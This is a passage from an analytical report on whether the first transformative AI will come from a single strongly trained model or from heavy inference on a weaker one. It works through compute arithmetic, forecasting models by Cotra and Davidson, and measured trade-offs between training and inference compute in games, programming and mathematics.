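# Will the first transformative AI be a single trained model or heavy inference on a weaker one?

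## What the question asks, and the compute terms it needs

A developer who wants a more capable AI system can use more computation in training, which produces a stronger model, or use more each time the model runs, which gets better results from the existing model. For example, two systems might each produce much the same statistical analysis of a drug trial, a job that would take an expert a week. The first uses a model that finishes the job in a single routine run, at the price any customer pays. The second uses a weaker model that makes a mistake in most runs, so its operators start thousands of runs, have test programs, other models and a few people check the results, and keep the analysis that passes.

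The question is whether the first AI to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did will be a single strong model or a weaker one run with much more inference compute. The answer affects when the change could come, since weaker models exist before stronger ones. It also affects how sudden the change would be, because a weak model that needs thousands of runs per job can do far fewer jobs at once than a strong model with the same compute.

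### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

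- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- They could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half its wages, unaided and at roughly what it costs to employ people.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

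Only the employment route limits how expensive the system can be, which matters a lot for heavy inference. A system that needs five thousand runs to do a bookkeeper's weekly work would probably be too expensive to qualify by that route. The same system could still qualify through battery chemistry research, because a technology that remakes the economy would justify paying for an enormous number of runs. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an expensive system and still disagree on whether it is transformative, because they have different routes in mind.

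Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that transformative AI would make growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is a far higher bar than ordinary talk of AI "transforming" an industry. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers use the word for quite different things. They distinguished a permanent change in one domain (as nuclear weapons changed war), a general-purpose technology such as electricity, and a break like the industrial revolution. This report uses the word only in the last sense, so AI that most firms use and profit from would not qualify, because that would only make it comparable to electricity.

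Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Looser definitions don't consider cost or profit, so a machine could count as AGI even if it cost so much to run that it barely affected the economy.

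AI could also be transformative without matching humans at everything. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as a whole, but lacks many other human abilities. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be superhuman at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

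### Parameters, tokens and a forward pass

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model handles text in tokens, pieces averaging about three quarters of an English word. In one forward pass, the computer uses the parameters and the text so far to predict the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes. The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication.

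*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) explains that the compute for a pass grows with the size of the model because, in a simple network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore uses about 2N FLOP to generate one token.

Training costs more per token. The computer makes the same forward pass over each token of the training text (2N), and then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much again (4N). For a training text of D tokens:

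- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

Google's language model PaLM is a convenient example because Google published its size (540 billion parameters) and the amount of training data (780 billion tokens) in 2022. PaLM is old and small by current standards, but the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing these numbers for their best models. A week of expert work comes to 432,000 tokens, assuming three tokens a second for forty hours. Three tokens a second is about the pace of human speech, and Cotra also thought that a few forward passes a second would match human speed.

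| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training PaLM | 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating one token | 2 × 540 billion | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| One run of a week's work | 432,000 tokens | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Five thousand such runs | 2.2 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10^21 |

The training figure agrees with the one in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report. (Nobody should think PaLM could do a week of expert work. The table is only about what the arithmetic costs.)

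Five thousand attempts at one job use about a thousandth of the compute of the training run. A company that has trained a model easily has the resources to do that for a single important project, but doing it for a thousand projects would take about as much compute as the training run itself. Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by the compute per generated token, 2N, gives 3D, so a model has used as much compute in service as in training once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for PaLM is 2.3 trillion.

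Both formulas are approximations. Cotra estimates that typical networks use about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of their parameters on any given token, so N should count only the ones in use. Very long texts take additional compute because the model has to relate each new token to everything before it. None of this matters much when the differences being compared are factors of a hundred or a thousand.

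### The ordinary-budget test

Every deployed model uses inference. In the case Cotra described to Filan, a single trained model changes the world because people run copies of it everywhere, and together those copies would use an immense amount of inference compute. Inference per task, rather than total inference, therefore distinguishes the two systems in the drug-trial example. Ten million copies that each do one person's job with a routine amount of compute still count as a single good model, while ten thousand copies working on the same job, with a checker to pick the best result, count as heavy inference.

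The ordinary budget is the inference compute people normally use on a task. The test throughout this report is whether the model reaches the threshold at that budget or only far above it.

Let C(T, I) be the capability of a system with training compute T and inference compute I per task. Let C* be the capability at which AI becomes transformative, and let I₀ be the ordinary inference compute per task. A single trained model is transformative if C(T, I₀) ≥ C*. Heavy inference on a weaker model is transformative if C(T, I₀) < C* but C(T, I) ≥ C* for some I far larger than I₀.

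There is no principled threshold for how much more inference compute than usual counts as heavy inference. A factor of two or three is ordinary variation between users, but a factor of a thousand is a different way of using a model. Cases in between will be arguable.

A harder problem is that I₀ changes over time. As prices fall and people get used to paying for longer runs, an amount of inference that seems extravagant one year may be standard two years later. Someone defending the single-model answer could wait until heavy inference became cheap and then call it ordinary. The fair approach is to set I₀ at the budget that is routine when the system crosses the threshold. Karnofsky's comparison with the cost of employing people is a useful second benchmark, since wages change much more slowly than the price of compute.

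### Three possible answers

One possibility is that a single model is transformative in ordinary use. In this case, further training keeps improving models until one is good enough with a routine amount of inference. Heavier use of earlier models falls short, perhaps because its gains level off or because it is too expensive to matter outside a few laboratories.

Another possibility is that a weaker model becomes transformative through heavy inference. This requires extra inference to substitute for missing training over several orders of magnitude, so that a model that falls well short in normal use can still reach the threshold. People might let it reason for a very long time, sample many attempts, or divide the work among thousands of copies.

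The first transformative system could also need nearly as much training and inference compute as developers can supply. In this case, the two are poor substitutes for each other, and scaling either one alone runs into diminishing returns before the threshold. The best model available barely reaches the threshold with an enormous inference budget. It falls short with an ordinary budget, and an older model falls short with any budget.

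This last system counts as inference-heavy under the ordinary-budget test, so we need a further check to distinguish it from a weaker model that gets there on inference alone. The check is whether any affordable amount of extra inference would make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The top model was convenient but unnecessary if it would; otherwise, the system needed both the top model and heavy inference. Most of the disagreement is about this rate of exchange between training and inference compute, and whether it holds on the tasks that matter for the economy.

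### Why forecasters started from the single model

For several years the best-known way to put a date on transformative AI was Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020, and it is built around a single model. Cotra asked how much training compute a "transformative model" would need, and when some project could afford it. She started from the human brain, which she took to perform very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and guessed that a transformative model designed by people in 2020 would need about ten times that. Cotra then estimated the training cost with a formula:

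training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Its central value is 10^16 FLOP. H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such stretches training requires, which grows with the parameter count P (about 3 × 10^14 in her central case). Median training compute ranges from about 10^31 FLOP when H is close to a second to about 10^38 FLOP when H is closer to several years.

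According to Epoch AI, this brain-sized network was Cotra's main anchor, with 65% of the weight split across three versions of it. She divided most of the rest among estimates based on the human genome, the computation a brain performs while growing up (about 10^28 FLOP) and all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history (about 10^41 FLOP). She reserved 10% for the possibility that all these estimates were too low. After projecting algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending, she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

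In this framework, inference is a fixed quantity, F, roughly the computation of a brain working at human speed. The formula uses F to work out how much compute training takes. It has no term that lets a developer make up for an undertrained model by running it a thousand times as long. Anyone who forecasts the date this way therefore assumes the ordinary inference budget without having to argue for it.

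Cotra told Filan that the single model was a proxy concrete enough to forecast, and that transformative AI could come earlier if hand-written programs and a collection of specialised models did the job together. Epoch AI describes the date for training one big model as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI by any route. The proxy was reasonable because training compute is easy to measure and had a long record to extrapolate, while in 2020 there was little comparable evidence on what large amounts of inference could achieve, but these reasons for using it aren't evidence that the single model will come first.

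Davidson loosened the assumption in 2023. He kept the same distribution over training requirements but allowed that enormous amounts of runtime compute could bring full automation sooner. His median date for AGI was 2043, against 2053 for biological anchors. The ten-year difference isn't all due to inference, because he also allowed for larger training budgets and for AI speeding up AI research. He noted that AGI might be many narrow systems working together, and thought this fitted his model better than one general system.

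The original date now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds the premises impressively accurate but the conclusion about twenty years off, and notes that Cotra had moved her date to 2040 by 2022. The error is weak evidence for or against heavy inference, since faster progress in algorithms or larger budgets would also bring forward the date for a single model.

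The other two answers became serious contenders when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Developers train these models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and answers to hard problems tend to improve as the chain gets longer. People had sampled many answers from one model before then, but for most users the compute behind a reply had depended almost entirely on its length. Reasoning models let customers pay for more thought on a given question, and developers began to report how scores rose with the amount. Developers also began to sell long reasoning as a normal product, so the ordinary budget went up.

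## Why heavy use of a weaker model could get there first

Anyone who can run a model with the usual amount of compute can also use more on an important job. A model that falls just short of the threshold in everyday use might therefore cross it with a thousand times the usual compute per job, well before a better-trained model can cross it without the extra compute. This basic case for heavy inference is almost impossible to deny in its general form, but it proves less than it seems to.

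### The argument in symbols

The symbols are those of the ordinary-budget test: C(T, I) for capability, C* for the transformative threshold and I₀ for the ordinary budget. Suppose that training compute T grows over time as developers train better models, and let I_max be the most inference per task that anyone can and will pay for. Two dates matter:

- The ordinary date is the first on which C(T, I₀) ≥ C*.
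- The any-budget date is the first on which C(T, I) ≥ C* for some I no larger than I_max.

The any-budget date can't be later than the ordinary date, because a model that crosses the threshold at the ordinary budget has crossed it at a budget its developer can afford.

This argument is nearly a tautology, because having more options can't delay a developer. It doesn't depend on how AI works, or even on extra inference being helpful, since a developer who found that it made results worse would go back to the ordinary budget. But "no later" includes "on the same day", so the argument gives no reason to expect heavy inference to get there first. The real dispute is over how much sooner it would get there, if at all.

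Heavy inference may give no head start even if it helps a good deal, because models arrive in steps. Suppose each new model has ten times the effective training compute of the last (one order of magnitude, or OOM), and the heaviest affordable use of a model is worth 0.3 OOMs of training. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two models, there is a 30% chance that heavy use of the older one reaches it. Otherwise, the newer model crosses it in ordinary use on the day it comes out. Heavy inference guarantees a head start only if it is worth at least as much as the step between models.

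### How long the lead would be

If heavy inference does get there first, the length of its lead is a simple division:

lead time = OOMs of training compute saved ÷ OOMs a year of growth in effective training compute

The OOMs saved are the difference, in orders of magnitude, between the training compute needed to reach C* with the ordinary inference budget and the smaller amount needed with I_max. "Effective" compute counts better algorithms as if they were more hardware, so an algorithm that gets the same result with a third of the operations triples effective compute.

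Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the detailed version of his 2023 study, uses the same division, but to estimate the time between a weaker AI and AGI. In his worked example the two are six OOMs of effective compute apart. Spending on training grows by 30% a year, computation per dollar by 40% and algorithmic efficiency by 40%. Compounded continuously, these rates triple effective compute each year, which is about half an OOM, so the six OOMs take 13 years.

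His growth rates now look slow. If training compute instead grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the combined growth is fifteenfold, or 1.18 OOMs, a year, and avoiding the need for one OOM saves about ten months. The table shows how much this depends on the growth rates, which are all illustrative rather than measured.

| Growth in training compute, per year | Improvement in algorithms, per year | Effective growth, per year | OOMs a year | Lead per OOM saved |
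|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 1.18 | 10 months |
| 5x | 10x | 50x | 1.70 | 7 months |
| 5x | 30x | 150x | 2.18 | 5.5 months |
| 1.6x | 3x | 4.8x | 0.68 | 18 months |
| 2x (Davidson's example) | 1.5x | 3x | 0.48 | 25 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lead because the better-trained model arrives sooner. AI that helps with AI research would have the same effect. In Davidson's simulations, automation makes progress towards AGI about 2.5 times as fast overall, which would cut a ten-month lead to four months. But some algorithmic progress consists of better ways to use inference, which lengthens the lead by increasing the OOMs saved.

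The fourth row allows for slower growth in training compute. *Counting AGIs* (cash and Taylor, 2024), which estimates how many copies of the first AGI could run, extends Epoch AI's projections of the largest feasible training runs to 2040. In this projection, the runs grow about fourfold a year until 2029. After 2030, electricity supply limits growth to about 1.6-fold a year, and saving an order of magnitude is then worth a year and a half.

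They also listed reasons why progress might stall around human level, including a government pause on frontier development and a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of new chips. They had in mind a stall just after AGI, but a stall just before it would matter more here, because data centres would keep running existing models on the chips they already have. If training stops growing, the divisor in the formula falls towards zero, and heavy use of the last model trained becomes the only way to make further progress.

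The number of OOMs saved is harder to estimate than the growth rate. If a thousandfold increase in inference improved performance as much as a hundredfold increase in training, it would save two OOMs, for a lead of 20 months on the first row. If it matched only a twofold increase in training, the lead would be three months. The ratio has to be measured by experiment, and it may differ between tasks such as proving theorems and running a sales department.

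The weaker model does need somewhat less compute to run, because it is usually smaller. Davidson estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute usually raises the compute needed to run a model tenfold, which follows from enlarging the model and its training data in equal proportion. A developer who uses a hundredth of the training compute can therefore generate ten times as many tokens with the same inference compute.

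### Where extra inference stops helping

The formula assumes that some affordable amount of inference reaches the threshold, which may not be true. If C(T, I) levels off below C* as I increases, the model can't become transformative however long it runs.

cash and Taylor set out two extreme possibilities. At one end, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might already amount to AGI if someone wrote the right software around it and paid for enough inference. At the other, a large enough training run might produce a model that solves any problem at the first attempt, without reasoning at length. They expected developers to use both methods, so that the first AGI would be unlikely to perform at human level "out of the box".

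The GPT-4 possibility would require the gains from inference to continue across many orders of magnitude on every kind of work, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Repeated attempts help when the model sometimes gets the answer right. If it has never learned how a certain battery electrolyte breaks down, its ten-thousandth design may have the same flaw as its first. The system could learn what its training left out by reading papers and ordering laboratory tests, but it would still have to understand the results, and a person or a program would still have to recognise the good design among the bad ones.

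The gains from extra inference are also likely to level off at different points for different tasks, which makes the choice between the two answers less clear-cut. As cash and Taylor point out, a well-designed system wouldn't spend hours on a question it can answer immediately, such as who starred in a film. It would save long reasoning for problems it can't solve otherwise. So the first transformative system might use an ordinary amount of compute for most tasks and thousands of times as much for a few hard ones. It would still count as inference-heavy if it needed those hard tasks to reach the threshold.

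The tasks that are hardest to automate may also be the ones people will pay most for. In Davidson's economic model, a task becomes less important to the economy once AI can do it in bulk, and the tasks left to humans become more important. If AI did 90% of tasks and everyone moved to the remaining 10%, their output would limit all further growth. A company would then have good reason to pay for heavy inference on work that had never been worth the expense. I_max varies by task and tends to be highest on the tasks the model does worst.

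### Able to do the work, or able to change the economy

A single brilliant result at enormous cost wouldn't change the economy. Davidson distinguishes between tasks that AI can perform and tasks that it could fully automate. If the world had only enough chips to run one copy of an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks, that AI could automate almost nothing. To replace people at a task, AI has to match their total output. If the world's workers write a billion emails a day, the AI has to write more than a billion that are just as useful.

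Davidson leaves the cost of running the AI out of his main metric because he expected it to be low. When he wrote, a chip that performs 10^14 FLOP per second rented for about a dollar an hour, so if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, matching it would cost about $10 an hour. He adds in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task may instead be very expensive to run and become cheaper later, in which case the date when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful to track.

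Heavy inference can cost more per hour than all but a few jobs pay. A model that costs $10 an hour to run on an ordinary inference budget would cost $1,000 an hour at a hundred times that budget and $10,000 at a thousand times.

The inequality between the two dates still holds despite this objection, but the gap shrinks. For ordinary employment, I_max must be the most inference per task that is still cheaper than a person. If the person costs $50 an hour and the model $10, the developer can use at most five times the ordinary budget, an increase of 0.7 OOMs. Even if inference replaced training one for one, the lead would be about seven months on the first row of the table. Falling prices would raise this limit. If ordinary use cost five cents an hour, the budget could increase a thousandfold.

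Heavy inference is much more practical for research, which needs far fewer workers. Davidson guesses that about 20,000 good researchers were working on AI software in the early 2020s. Matching all of them for 2,000 hours each at $1,000 an hour would cost $40 billion a year. A government or one of the largest companies could afford that, but nobody could pay such rates to replace the world's office workers.

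A heavily run model could therefore be the first AI able to do everything, while a later model is the first to change the economy. The earlier system might even have helped design the later one. Most arguments for heavy inference support the claim about ability much better than the claim about economic effect.

In a footnote that cash and Taylor quote from the second part of his study, Davidson himself writes that AI will be able to do every task with a huge amount of runtime compute before it can do every task cheaply. Each equivalent of a human worker will be expensive, so at first "your AGI workforce will be smaller than your human one". In his model, AI takes over all of software research much earlier if spare runtime compute can make up for missing training compute.

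The spare compute would come from the chips used for training, which can run the model afterwards. Davidson considers a case where AGI takes 10^32 FLOP to train over four months, and each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second to match one person. A tenth of the training hardware could then run 100 million AI researchers, or 5,000 for each of the 20,000 human researchers. A developer could therefore use a weaker model, give each AI worker several thousand times the compute, and still match the human workforce.

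But the surplus depends on AGI being very expensive to train. With a training run of 10^28 FLOP, the same calculation gives only 10,000 AI researchers, half the number of human researchers, which leaves no compute for heavy inference. Forecasts have moved towards earlier dates and smaller training runs, which weakens this part of the case. However, the figure of 10^16 FLOP per second comes from guesses about the brain, and language models seem to need much less. By Davidson's estimates for GPT-4, a copy that writes ten tokens a second uses about 10^13 FLOP per second. At that rate, the smaller training run would support 10 million researchers, which would again leave plenty of compute for heavy inference.

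### Whether inference can stand in for training

A reader's comment on *Counting AGIs* states the inference-heavy view most directly. The essay mostly describes a scenario in which someone trains an AGI and then runs copies of it. The commenter thought the first transformative AI probably wouldn't arrive this way, because many ways of using compute at inference could make a not-quite-transformative model transformative. The first such system would barely reach that level, and only by using "ALL the tricks and compute". One of the tricks might be a swarm of millions of copies, which the commenter counted as another form of inference scaling. The commenter therefore didn't expect any one copy to be transformative by itself.

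The same commenter rejected the idea that a weaker model could get there on inference alone, doubting that these tricks can "funge" against (be exchanged for) training compute. The commenter expected each kind of training to reach diminishing returns, followed by each kind of inference, and thought developers would have to push both to that point. On this view, last year's model would fall short whatever the budget.

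Taylor agreed that training a model and then copying it was far from the only possibility. He pointed to a passage in the essay about models that start below human level and make up the difference with inference. He said the essay's last estimation method accounted for trading off training and inference compute, because it applies a multiplier for the extra tokens a model needs to match a person.

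That answers only part of the objection. A multiplier gives the cost of a system if enough tokens will do the job. The commenter claimed that no number of tokens would be enough for a weaker model, in which case there is no multiplier to apply. The method works for the top model running at great expense, but it can't show that last year's model would have succeeded too.

If the commenter is right, the lead-time formula also stops working. Suppose the threshold requires both a certain amount of training and a hundred times today's ordinary inference budget, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. More training won't produce a model that crosses the threshold at today's ordinary budget. The expensive system keeps its lead until a hundredfold budget becomes routine, so the length of the lead depends on how fast inference gets cheaper. If the routine budget rose tenfold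 a year, the lead would last two years, however quickly training grew. Heavy inference would come first by a wide margin, but it couldn't do so with a much weaker model.

### How long the first system would stay expensive

Another reader accepted that the first AGI would probably rely on extremely inefficient uses of inference, but thought this would last too briefly to matter in a forecast. A system that counts as AGI and runs on far more compute than a brain should be able to find the obvious waste in its own operation, so the reader expected most of the inefficiency to disappear within hours or a few days.

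The reply was that such a system would be like adding one extra Einstein. That might make AI laboratories 1.2 times as productive, with gains that compound slowly and smoothly apart from the occasional breakthrough.

The reader who had predicted days then distinguished two kinds of discovery. A new idea about the underlying algorithm requires experiments and a complete retraining of the model, so this kind of progress would usually be gradual. A better way of organising the inference needs no retraining, so researchers can test it quickly and cheaply, and the reader expected substantial improvements in days rather than years. The counterargument was that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading AI researcher, can already make both kinds of discovery, yet nobody sees jumps every few days.

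If algorithms improve threefold a year and the new system makes that work 1.2 times as fast, the formula gives a lead of a little over nine months per OOM saved, down from about ten. Even that speedup looks generous for one researcher, because with 20,000 people already at work, one more would have to do the work of 4,000 to raise the total by a fifth.

The rejoinder is weak because it assumes there would be only one Einstein. An organisation that can afford one can often afford more, and Davidson's figures suggest what a large number of them could do. He estimates that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms took about 40,000 researcher-years in the early 2020s (20,000 people for two years). If each of his 100 million AI researchers needed a thousand times the compute he assumed, there would be enough compute for 100,000 of them. At that rate, they would produce the first doubling in about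 five months. But removing a thousandfold inefficiency takes ten doublings, and Davidson expects each one to be far harder by the time AGI arrives.

Hours or days would therefore be possible only if the waste in a new inference system were much easier to remove than the waste in ordinary algorithms. Some of it probably would be, since nobody would have had years to tune the new system. The first tenfold reduction might come quickly. But even cheap experiments take time to run. If the system takes a week to finish a job, its developers need about a week to learn whether a change has helped, unless results on short jobs reliably predict results on long ones.

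## How much training compute extra inference can replace

The lead-time formula depends on how much training compute extra inference can replace. Researchers have measured this for board games, programming contests, school mathematics and science questions. In most of these cases, saving one OOM of training takes one to two OOMs of extra inference, and the total saving is limited to one or two OOMs. Extra inference may replace more training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and may replace none on the hardest problems.

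### Curves of equal performance

An equal-performance curve shows every combination of training compute and inference compute per task that earns the same score, such as 70% on a science exam. With training on the horizontal axis and inference on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude, the curve slopes downwards because a model with less training requires more inference to reach that score.

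The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate, the number of OOMs of extra inference that replace one OOM of training:

exchange rate = −(change in log I) ÷ (change in log T), for constant C(T, I)

Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds *a* points to the score and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds *b* points. A model with one OOM less training compute scores *a* points lower, so it needs *a* ÷ *b* OOMs more inference to reach the same score. If training adds 12 points and inference adds 8, the rate is 1.5 OOMs of inference per OOM of training.

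The trade between training and inference stops at both ends of the curve. At the upper left, the curve becomes vertical because more inference no longer improves the weaker model's results, so it can't make up for less training. At the lower right, the curve becomes flat because the stronger model already answers in one short attempt, which further training can't shorten. The length of the sloping part between them matters as much as its steepness, since even an excellent exchange rate is of little use if it holds for only half an OOM. The commenter who doubted that inference can "funge" against training was in effect claiming that the sloping part is short.

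Studies that count tokens or attempts somewhat overstate how much extra inference compute a weaker model needs, because it uses less compute per token. By Davidson's rule of thumb, a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as much compute per token. If it needs 15 times as many tokens as the stronger model, it uses only about five times as many FLOP.

### Board games and poker

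The studies up to 2024 are dated because they used weak models and predate reasoning models, but they include the most controlled experiment. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which the network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the size of this tree can be changed after training. Jones used 64 positions (nodes) per search in training, then tested some of the networks with 1 to 512.

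On a 9×9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training compute let him cut the search about 15-fold without losing strength, an exchange rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude of search for each order of magnitude of training. The relationship was a straight line on logarithmic axes until the search was down to a single node. Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. He attributed this to search only having to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

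Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, later repeated and extended the experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They found that the rate depends on how well the program plays. At low levels of play, saving one OOM of training took a little more than 1.6 OOMs of search. Close to perfect play, 1.1 OOMs of search replaced 1.6 OOMs of training, because bigger networks alone stopped improving some way short of perfection and only more search took them further. At perfect play, a single combination minimised both kinds of compute, so neither could replace the other.

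Poker is the usual example of inference replacing training compute at a much better rate. Noam Brown, now a researcher at OpenAI, helped build the poker program Claudico, which lost to four top professionals in 2015, and its successor, Libratus, beat top professionals in 2017. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a key component of Libratus. The program starts with an approximate strategy for the whole game and, during play, works out a better one for the situation it has reached. Brown uses a scaling result from that paper in his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), to show how important this kind of planning is. According to the notes to a 2025 interview with him, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, one unit of test-time compute is worth a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

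The ten-thousandfold trade may not work again. Going from no search to some search is a single large improvement, so we can't use it to predict the value of the next tenfold increase. In Hex, where Jones varied the search over a wide range, search compute replaced training compute at a rate close to one for one. Both games also have fixed rules, so a program can play out the consequences of a move perfectly, which is possible in hardly any paid work.

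### Epoch's estimates for each technique

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute extra inference can replace for several techniques. Because the exchange rate gradually worsens towards the ends of each curve, they counted only the part where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1, which they called the span of efficient exchange. The table gives the largest span they found for each technique.

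| Technique | Tested on | Training compute | Inference compute | What it can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | Language | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs | Inference |
| Pruning (deleting the least useful parameters) | Images | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | Inference |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs | Either |
| Many attempts, all checked | Programming | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | Training |
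| Many attempts, ten checked | Programming | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs | Training |

Both programming rows come from AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests. If a quick test can check every attempt, a million times as much inference replaces three OOMs of training compute. If the system has to choose ten attempts to submit, the training compute replaced drops to one OOM, because the system often picks the wrong ones. Both rows use the same model and contest problems, so the two-OOM difference is due to the checking alone.

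The figure of six orders of magnitude is uncertain. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated their formula over twice the range of their data to get it, and said they had low confidence in the result. They also tried the formula on Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, whose success rate levelled off after enough attempts, even when a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. They suspected that AlphaCode's success rate would also level off if it ran for long enough.

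Combining techniques usually replaces less training compute than the sum of what each replaces alone. In Hex, varying network size and search size together gave a tradeoff nearly as large as the two separate tradeoffs added together, but Villalobos and Atkinson thought this was a special case. For example, tree search and repeated attempts both query the model many times, so using both probably adds little. They expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, and no more than three or four even if someone invented new techniques of a similar kind.

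Their overall estimates for language models of the GPT-4 generation were:

- On most language tasks, one or two OOMs of inference would save about one OOM of training. They excluded tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills.
- On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts, two or three OOMs would save about two.
- On tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures, five or six OOMs would save three or four. They had seen this only in programming and formal proofs.

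The study's middle estimate of two orders of magnitude is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, not counting better algorithms. This implies that heavy inference could imitate the next generation of model on some tasks. A big gap in the study is that it has no fitted curve for chain of thought (written-out reasoning), because in 2023 users could only turn it on or off.

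At a rate of 1.5, replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 30 times the inference compute. As the PaLM figures showed, an OOM of training is still vastly more compute than an OOM of inference on one task. Someone with a single problem to solve would therefore much rather use 30 times the inference than ten times the training, but someone with a billion problems might not, because each problem needs the extra inference.

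### A small model against a larger one

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measures the trade-off between training and inference compute by comparing two ways to spend the same total, counting both training and all later use. One is to train a model with about 14 times as many parameters as a smaller model, on the same data, and let it answer each question once. The other is to keep the smaller model and spend all the compute saved on extra inference.

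Let M be the ratio of the two models' sizes, and let R be the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number in its training data. Using the standard formulas of 6ND for training and 2ND for inference, the smaller model can then afford

M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

times its ordinary inference. With M = 14, the three values of R in the study give these budgets:

| R | Relative to the small model's single answer | Relative to the large model's single answer |
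|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times | 1.1 times |

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, to revise its own answers and to judge individual steps of a solution. They took the questions from MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and divided them into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model got each one right in 2,048 attempts.

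The small model with extra inference generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions, as long as use was light. The larger model was usually better on hard questions or under heavy use. Extra inference barely helped on the very hardest questions.

Fourteen times the training compute is 1.15 OOMs, and 18 times the inference is 1.27 OOMs, so these results imply an exchange rate of at most 1.1 OOMs of inference per OOM of training wherever the small model won with light use. On the easiest questions, the small model could win even with heavy use, when it had barely more inference than the larger model, so the extra training added almost nothing there. On the hardest questions, the rate was higher than 1.1, perhaps much higher.

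The set-up favours inference. The larger model got only one attempt, so the study can't show that the smaller one would keep up if both ran for a long time. The equal-compute comparison also grouped questions by their true difficulty, which nobody knows in practice, and Snell and colleagues left out the compute needed to estimate it. On the other hand, they tried only simple methods and expected better ones to follow.

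Difficulty in this study is relative to a particular model. A problem in the hardest group for one model may be of medium difficulty for a model with more training, and extra inference can then help solve it. So more training both raises a heavily used model's score directly and increases the number of problems that extra inference can help it solve.

### Reasoning models on science questions

The most recent estimate, from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), covers models that do reason at length. He wanted to know whether a legal cap on training compute would still restrain AI if developers could compensate with more inference. He did the work as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed such a cap. The paper doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

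He collected public benchmark results, grouped the models by estimated training compute, and averaged the top ten scores at each level of token use. Models in one group needed about 111,300 output tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million.

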